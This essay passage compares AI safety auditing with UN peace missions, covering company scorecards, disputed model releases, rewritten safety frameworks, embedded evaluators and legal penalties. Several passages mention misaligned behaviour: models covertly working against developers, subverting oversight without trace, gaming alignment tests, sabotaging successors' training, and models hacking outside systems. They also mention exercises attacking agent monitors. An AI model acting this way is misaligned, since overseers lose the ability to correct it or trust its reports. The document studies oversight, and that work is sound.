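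The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme risks. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The table compares these grades with the two earlier sets of scores.

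| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Wording of safety framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

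The index grades companies against the experts' standards rather than the companies' own promises, so a company could keep every promise and still fail. The three scorecards rank the companies in a broadly similar order, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely mainly on companies' own documents and so favour companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

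For example, its entry on the Seoul commitments describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer. The entry therefore relies on self-reporting for the question an auditor would most want to answer, which is whether a developer does what its framework says.

The experts also found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers. Payment may matter less than it did in Gujarat if the testers are free to publish, but not every company discloses whether they are. OpenAI said outsiders had finished their testing only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model. Outside testing therefore came too late to prevent any harm from that use.

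### Disputed releases

Because scorecards average over many promises, a dispute over one release can show in more detail what outsiders were able to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

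Google published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the card did not mention outside testing at first. Twelve days later Google added a reference to outside testers but did not name them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its international pledges, in an open letter organised by PauseAI.

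Google DeepMind's commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling them, and that the UK government's AI Security Institute was among those who had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Google may have added the line about testers in response to criticism, or it may have planned to all along.

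The disagreement was partly about what counts as a release. Google had first offered the model under the label "Experimental", and the parliamentarians asked it to define deployment clearly. That spring, OpenAI relied on a different definition when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, 2025).

Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines for violations. The first prominent dispute under the law began within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards for such models, in case the AI deceived people or sabotaged safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those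 safeguards.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI answered that its framework required the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

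OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met its condition. An auditor with access to the model could have repeated the autonomy tests, but would have needed OpenAI's agreement to settle what the rule meant.

The Midas Project made another accusation against OpenAI in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, says that the company will assess each new model in four areas, including loss of control, and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but its reports on them give no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with California's law. It added that its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of both models, remained the foundation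 of its approach. The Midas Project objected that the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control.

Anyone can see that the reports omit the tiers, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned them internally and failed to publish them, or failed to do the assessment at all.

A list of disputes is one-sided, because watchdogs do not publicise the promises that companies keep. Developers do sometimes hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new advanced models. These decisions presumably cost the companies money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a published promise. But the companies made the decisions themselves, so they do not show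 what either would do if an outsider judged a model unsafe and the company disagreed.

### How companies rewrite their promises

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first, and xAI's framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. A draft from February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, who report this sequence, add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The thresholds were only in a draft, so xAI did not break a commitment by exceeding them. It may have removed them because they were badly chosen or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

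The same study tracked how xAI and Google DeepMind changed the wording of other promises in 2025:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | It "may" do so "if deemed necessary" |
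| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

The most important changes concern promises to stop. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in its February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some of the four companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that governments have not yet created a durable alternative.

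All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The new frameworks are in some tension with that promise, but a company can avoid openly breaking it by raising its threshold.

Rewriting commitments causes problems for a monitor even if the company is acting in good faith. Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps six. If it then deletes the other four, an auditor who reads only the current text will report 100% compliance instead of 60%, although the company's conduct has not changed. Replacing "will" with "may" has a similar effect, because a company that says it may do something has not broken a commitment if it doesn't do it.

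When a developer's promise depends on how its competitors behave, an auditor with access only to that developer cannot tell whether it was entitled to weaken a safeguard. If several companies have such clauses, one company that lowers its standards can also free all the others to do the same.

An AI developer can change its own policy without any outsider's consent, whereas a party to a peace agreement usually needs the other parties to agree to a change. The auditor can at least keep every version of the policy, judge each decision by the version in force at the time, and report any promise the company weakened shortly before a release.

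### The case for revision

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone had seen the capabilities they covered, so some thresholds were bound to measure the wrong thing. A company that had to keep every early promise might spend effort on a harmless capability and neglect a dangerous one nobody had foreseen. It would also have a reason to make its next promises as vague as possible.

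Another argument is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned. Outsiders had reason to doubt that any company would pause alone for long. They may learn more from a conditional promise that a company means to keep than from an absolute one that it would abandon under pressure.

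Revisions can also add protections. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. A company may also simplify its public text without weakening its internal practice.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a framework. It can help a company learn how to manage new risks, which requires freedom to experiment. It can also let outsiders hold the company to account, which requires specific promises that stay in place long enough to check. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to the first purpose, while new laws increasingly rely on them for the second.

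I think the arguments for revision are strong, but they do not justify revising commitments without explanation. Anthropic published detailed reasons for its February rewrite, while Stelling et al. found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. A company could also apply the old rules to any model it has already begun to test, which would preserve most of its flexibility but make it harder to rewrite a threshold just because a particular model had crossed it.

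### Measuring the effect of promises and auditors

Even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the promises changed anything, because the companies might have acted the same way without them. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but they had to do that anyway to sell the models.

In the same study, the seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection effect makes peace missions hard to judge. Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would not solve this problem, because the two groups differ in size, resources and often country.

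There is even less evidence on auditors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, describes outside assessments of compliance as limited. None of the scorecards or disputes compares a developer's conduct with and without an outside auditor, so they cannot show what difference an auditor makes. Embedded assessors, the subject of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), are too new to have much of a record.

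There are too few frontier developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat, but researchers could randomise promises instead of companies, much as Hyde compared places within one election. If a developer had made 40 promises specific enough to check, an auditor could choose 20 at random and tell the developer that it would examine those. A year later, the auditor would check all 40. If the developer had kept more of the 20 it expected to be examined than of the other 20, that would be evidence that the prospect of an audit had an effect.

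The developer might also move staff from the 20 unaudited promises to the ones it knew the auditor would check, as party agents in Ghana moved voters to unobserved registration centres. The difference between the two groups would then overstate the audit's effect.

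## Consent, access and penalties in AI verification compared with peace missions

A peace mission gets its authority from an agreement between the parties, a mandate, and sometimes a threat of sanctions. AI auditors now have some documents of their own, most of them written since September 2026. The clearest difference is that AI developers have so far promised each other very little.

### What developers have promised each other

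In Doyle and Sambanis's data, the odds of peacebuilding success were about eight times higher with a signed treaty. Unlike a treaty, a company's own safety policy involves no concessions from rivals, though some newer arrangements involve several companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the pact "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it "nonbinding".

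The Accord at first had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

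Like a treaty, the Accord has a common text, a common timetable and a body that meets with all the signatories. But the companies all make the same promise without making it in exchange for the others' promises. The Accord does not restrict how fast they build more capable models, which is what they compete over. The December deadlines also give no company a right to see its rivals' audits, so a developer that would add a burdensome safeguard if it knew the others had done so still has to guess whether they have. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

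Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could help rivals tell an accident from a deliberate breach, which Fortna considers one of the most useful things peacekeepers do. But the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

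OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closest to a settlement because it deals with the pace of development itself. The company's leaders, Altman and Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

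The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2, so lower scores are better. Perplexity would be easier to check than most other measures of capability, because an auditor could calculate it by running the model on a text the developer had never seen, without learning how the developer had trained the model.

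Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. That can make a model better at its work without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A ceasefire that limited tanks but not aircraft would have the same flaw, since both sides could buy aircraft instead.

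*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already released perplexity figures for its own models. So two rivals have now published comparable measurements and argued in public about what a limit should measure, which is roughly how negotiations begin. They have not agreed on a limit, who would judge whether safeguards are adequate, or what the others may do if one of them passes the limit early.

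Developers have also copied each other's promises without any agreement. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access" and called on every frontier company to do the same. Altman pledged within days that OpenAI would. Mowshowitz argues that the assessments OpenAI announced in November fall short of that pledge but plausibly satisfy the Accord, the joint agreement OpenAI cited. If he is right, the Accord's standard was easier for OpenAI to meet than the one its chief executive had set. Anthropic had no agreement with OpenAI that would entitle it to object.

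### Who admits the auditor, and what the auditor may publish

The table compares ONUSAL's terms in El Salvador with those of two AI assessments.

| | ONUSAL in El Salvador | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consented | Government and rebels | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Length | About four years | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks |
| Access | Any place, any person | Similar to an employee's | Chosen models, tests and records |
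| What the monitored party can remove from reports | Nothing | Non-public information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Who pays | UN member states | Donors, with free use of models from Anthropic | Transluce's own funds, with computing from OpenAI |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though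 it can require redactions.

The first results, which appeared on 5 November, came from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

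METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable because a public account of how to accelerate AI research would probably help others do so.

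Readers learn less from such a notice the more often the developer redacts harmless material. Suppose a fifth of the facts an assessor wants to publish would embarrass the developer, and the developer always blocks those. If it also blocks 10% of the harmless facts, 71% of the blocked facts are embarrassing, so a redaction is a warning sign. If it blocks 80% of the harmless facts, only 24% of the blocked facts are embarrassing, little more than the 20% among all the facts. Heavy redaction for honest reasons therefore makes it easier to hide embarrassing facts. After redactions on the scale METR describes, readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

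OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, and their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, testing whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | Judging the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour |
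| Goodfire | Studying the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each assessor and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

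The most restrictive condition is that Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before a release, for example if a misaligned model interferes with the training of its successor. It also argues that tests on finished models could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose earlier in development. Apollo's assessment includes internal use, so the restriction leaves a smaller gap than it would if Transluce were working alone.

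Apollo has a different restriction. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Interviews are therefore useful mainly as leads. This has one advantage, because Fey and Ramsay found that a go-between who only passes on the parties' own statements cannot help them. But if a breach left no record, an employee who knows of it cannot get it into the report against OpenAI's wishes. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the arrangement.

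All of these assessors depend on the company's continued consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff. He adds that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Their daily work is similar, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

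Some evidence suggests that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic gave METR more access a few months later. METR's November review of the next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

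An impartial monitor is meant to produce findings like the second one, which concerns a limit the company set for itself. Neither finding seems to have harmed Anthropic much, though. Mali expelled its UN mission after a report accused Malian soldiers of a massacre. Nobody will know how firm a developer's consent is until an assessor publishes a finding that would delay a valuable model or expose the company to a lawsuit.

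The Accord's deadline for auditors could make companies a little less likely to withdraw consent, because a company that dismissed its auditor would visibly differ from the other five. But each company only has to hire an auditor. The published deadlines do not specify what the auditor will see, what the company may redact, or who chooses the firm, and the trial in Gujarat showed the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. A short pilot with narrow access might meet the deadline as well as a year of close inspection would.

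### The public's missing consent

The people who would suffer most from an unsafe model have no part in any of these agreements. Civilians seldom sign peace agreements either, but they benefit when the fighting stops, and in Cambodia the UN gave them a vote. When Anthropic and METR decide how much evidence to redact, or OpenAI and Transluce agree to keep results on internal models private, the public learns less than it might want to know, and neither party is responsible for objecting on the public's behalf.

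A government could represent the public, but the American government also had other aims in the negotiations over the Accord. According to Basu, Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Like the "friends" that supported UN missions, the administration has real influence over the parties and its own reasons for using it.

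The federal testing centre might be more independent, but its position is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. This could be ordinary coordination, but it could also make the centre's findings less credible when they concern a company the White House likes or dislikes.

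### Who can act on an auditor's report

The UN Security Council can respond to a violation with sanctions or force, and donors can withhold aid, though such pressure took months in El Salvador and almost a year in Angola. The next table lists who could act on a damaging report about an AI developer.

| Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|
| White House, under the Accord | Criticise the company, or support tougher laws |
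| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release by OpenAI |

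SB 53, the California law that makes developers follow their published frameworks, also requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. California requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

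The fines are small. Basu cites a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion for OpenAI, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of that. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not by itself deter a breach that brought a valuable model to market a day sooner. But a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, and several violations can each carry a fine.

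European penalties are much larger. For the same developer, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require its provider to fix it or take it off the European market. A company that refuses consent can avoid these measures only by leaving that market.

A voluntary code of practice lets developers show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to use independent external evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign still has to follow the Act, so signing resembles consenting to one form of inspection to avoid a less predictable one.

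The auditors inside the companies are mostly separate from the officials with legal powers. METR shares some expertise with these officials by giving technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies these rules. It probably doesn't share its evidence, which it sees under agreements that let the companies keep it confidential. In El Salvador, the UN could take its monitors' findings directly to the Security Council. An AI assessor that finds a serious breach may be able to publish its conclusion, but the regulator has to collect the evidence again.

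OpenAI's terms partly avoid this problem because the unredacted report goes to a body that can act. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. This is probably the shortest path from an assessor's finding to a decision in the industry. But it runs entirely through OpenAI's own institutions, and outsiders may never learn that the committee received a warning and let the release go ahead.

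Investors may become more important. Anthropic warned in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. A company that sells shares to the public can be sued for misleading investors, so an auditor's report that contradicted its public statements about safety could become expensive. But most investors want higher returns, and a report that a company had skipped a slow test might not upset them. Large customers have a similar conflict, because the model they would have to give up may be the best one available.

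Employees see more than any auditor, and SB 53 protects those who work on severe risks when they report those risks. This protection probably does not cover embedded assessors, because they are not employees. Companies can also ignore warnings from employees. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

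Even a strong penalty may come too late. METR's finding about Anthropic's early warning threshold covered models as of 15 July and appeared 16 weeks later. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 32 weeks. METR did not start work until 12 August, so a permanent team could be faster. But an annual review or a two-year lawsuit would assess models that the company had long since replaced.

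### Helping developers comply and settling disputes

Multidimensional missions also trained police, ran elections and helped the parties resolve disagreements. An AI auditor with a comparable mandate would investigate accidents, settle disputes over what a commitment means, and help developers build safeguards and write verifiable commitments. Outside organisations already do some of this, but none does all of it.

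Help with safeguards is the most advanced. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour, first at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. Both times they found new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then repair. Goodfire also mainly helps with safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

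Advising a company can compromise a later judgement of it. An assessor that has helped design a monitoring system may be reluctant to report that the system fails. After the Enron scandal, the United States stopped financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. UN missions faced the same conflict when they trained a police force and also had to report that force's abuses. OpenAI has four assessors, so it could separate the roles by having Goodfire handle the repairs and Apollo, METR and Transluce issue the public verdicts.

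Auditing also needs more capacity. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's specialists will test models and safeguards. Accenture is a large consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, so it has relevant experience and perhaps a reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

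These auditors can find a breach only if a company has made a commitment specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test merely because its training taught it to pass such tests.

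Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI tests four such claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that models have not attempted to subvert it during internal use. One clear case would refute the second claim, but confirming it is harder because a model that subverted oversight successfully might leave no trace. Still, agreeing on such claims with an assessor is closer to negotiating an agreement than to publishing a policy.

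Outsiders have also begun to investigate accidents. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and about similar risks across the industry. A standing investigator could do the same after every serious accident, before rivals draw their own conclusions.

Nobody yet settles disputes about the commitments themselves. OpenAI's procedure for disagreements with its assessors covers access and redactions. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, only a court could have settled what OpenAI's framework required. The White House task force could become something like El Salvador's joint commission if it began to consider particular breaches in its meetings with the six companies, but so far it has published only deadlines.

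### How much power to give the auditor

The UN usually needs consent because the parties to a civil war are armed and their state is sovereign. AI developers, by contrast, are companies subject to national law. California and the European Commission do not need the consent of a developer such as OpenAI to regulate it. Developers can therefore refuse an auditor only because governments have let them, and governments can change that.

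Supporters of voluntary monitoring can reply that it already exists. Within about two months of Amodei's pledge, assessors had published findings from inside one leading developer and signed terms with another. Legislation would have taken longer and might have required the wrong tests. Companies may also be more candid with assessors who cannot punish them, and assessors are learning what access they need before anyone writes it into law. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it allows for stronger requirements.

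This case is persuasive as long as the terms keep improving. Gyges suspects that embedding a friendly organisation instead helps a company avoid real oversight. If he is right, access will stay narrow, redactions will grow, and companies will cite their assessors when they argue against regulation. Apollo, which wants the arrangement to work, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

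In June 2026, Amodei proposed a legal power to block a model's release. One argument for this power is that later penalties are weak, because a fine cannot recall a model that thieves have already copied or undo an attack. A developer would have to convince an official before release, much as a government had to satisfy the UN before a UN-supervised election could proceed, so it would have a strong reason to supply evidence. The power would also reassure a careful company, because its rivals would need the same approval.

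But a power to block releases would need a standard for when a model is too dangerous, and Cotra's description of the science suggests that no good one exists. With unreliable tests, a regulator would block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones, and its approval might make people less careful with those. An administration that could influence the testing centre could also favour one company over another. The power would need to cover training or internal use too, because a developer might use a model only internally.

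A national regulator's power also stops at the border. If American regulators delayed a model, a developer in China could take the lead, and neither government would believe the other's assurances without checking them. Inspection by a treaty body is the only one of these arrangements that directly addresses the fear of falling behind a rival. Inspectors from a body that both governments helped set up could confirm to each that the other was complying, and in theory this is what monitors do best. Strong rights of access have precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse.

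No member made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years. States had legal rights of inspection but were unwilling to use them against each other, perhaps because they feared political repercussions or a demand in return. States can also leave a treaty. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. An international inspectorate for AI would no longer need a developer's consent, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, either of which could veto any response by the Security Council.
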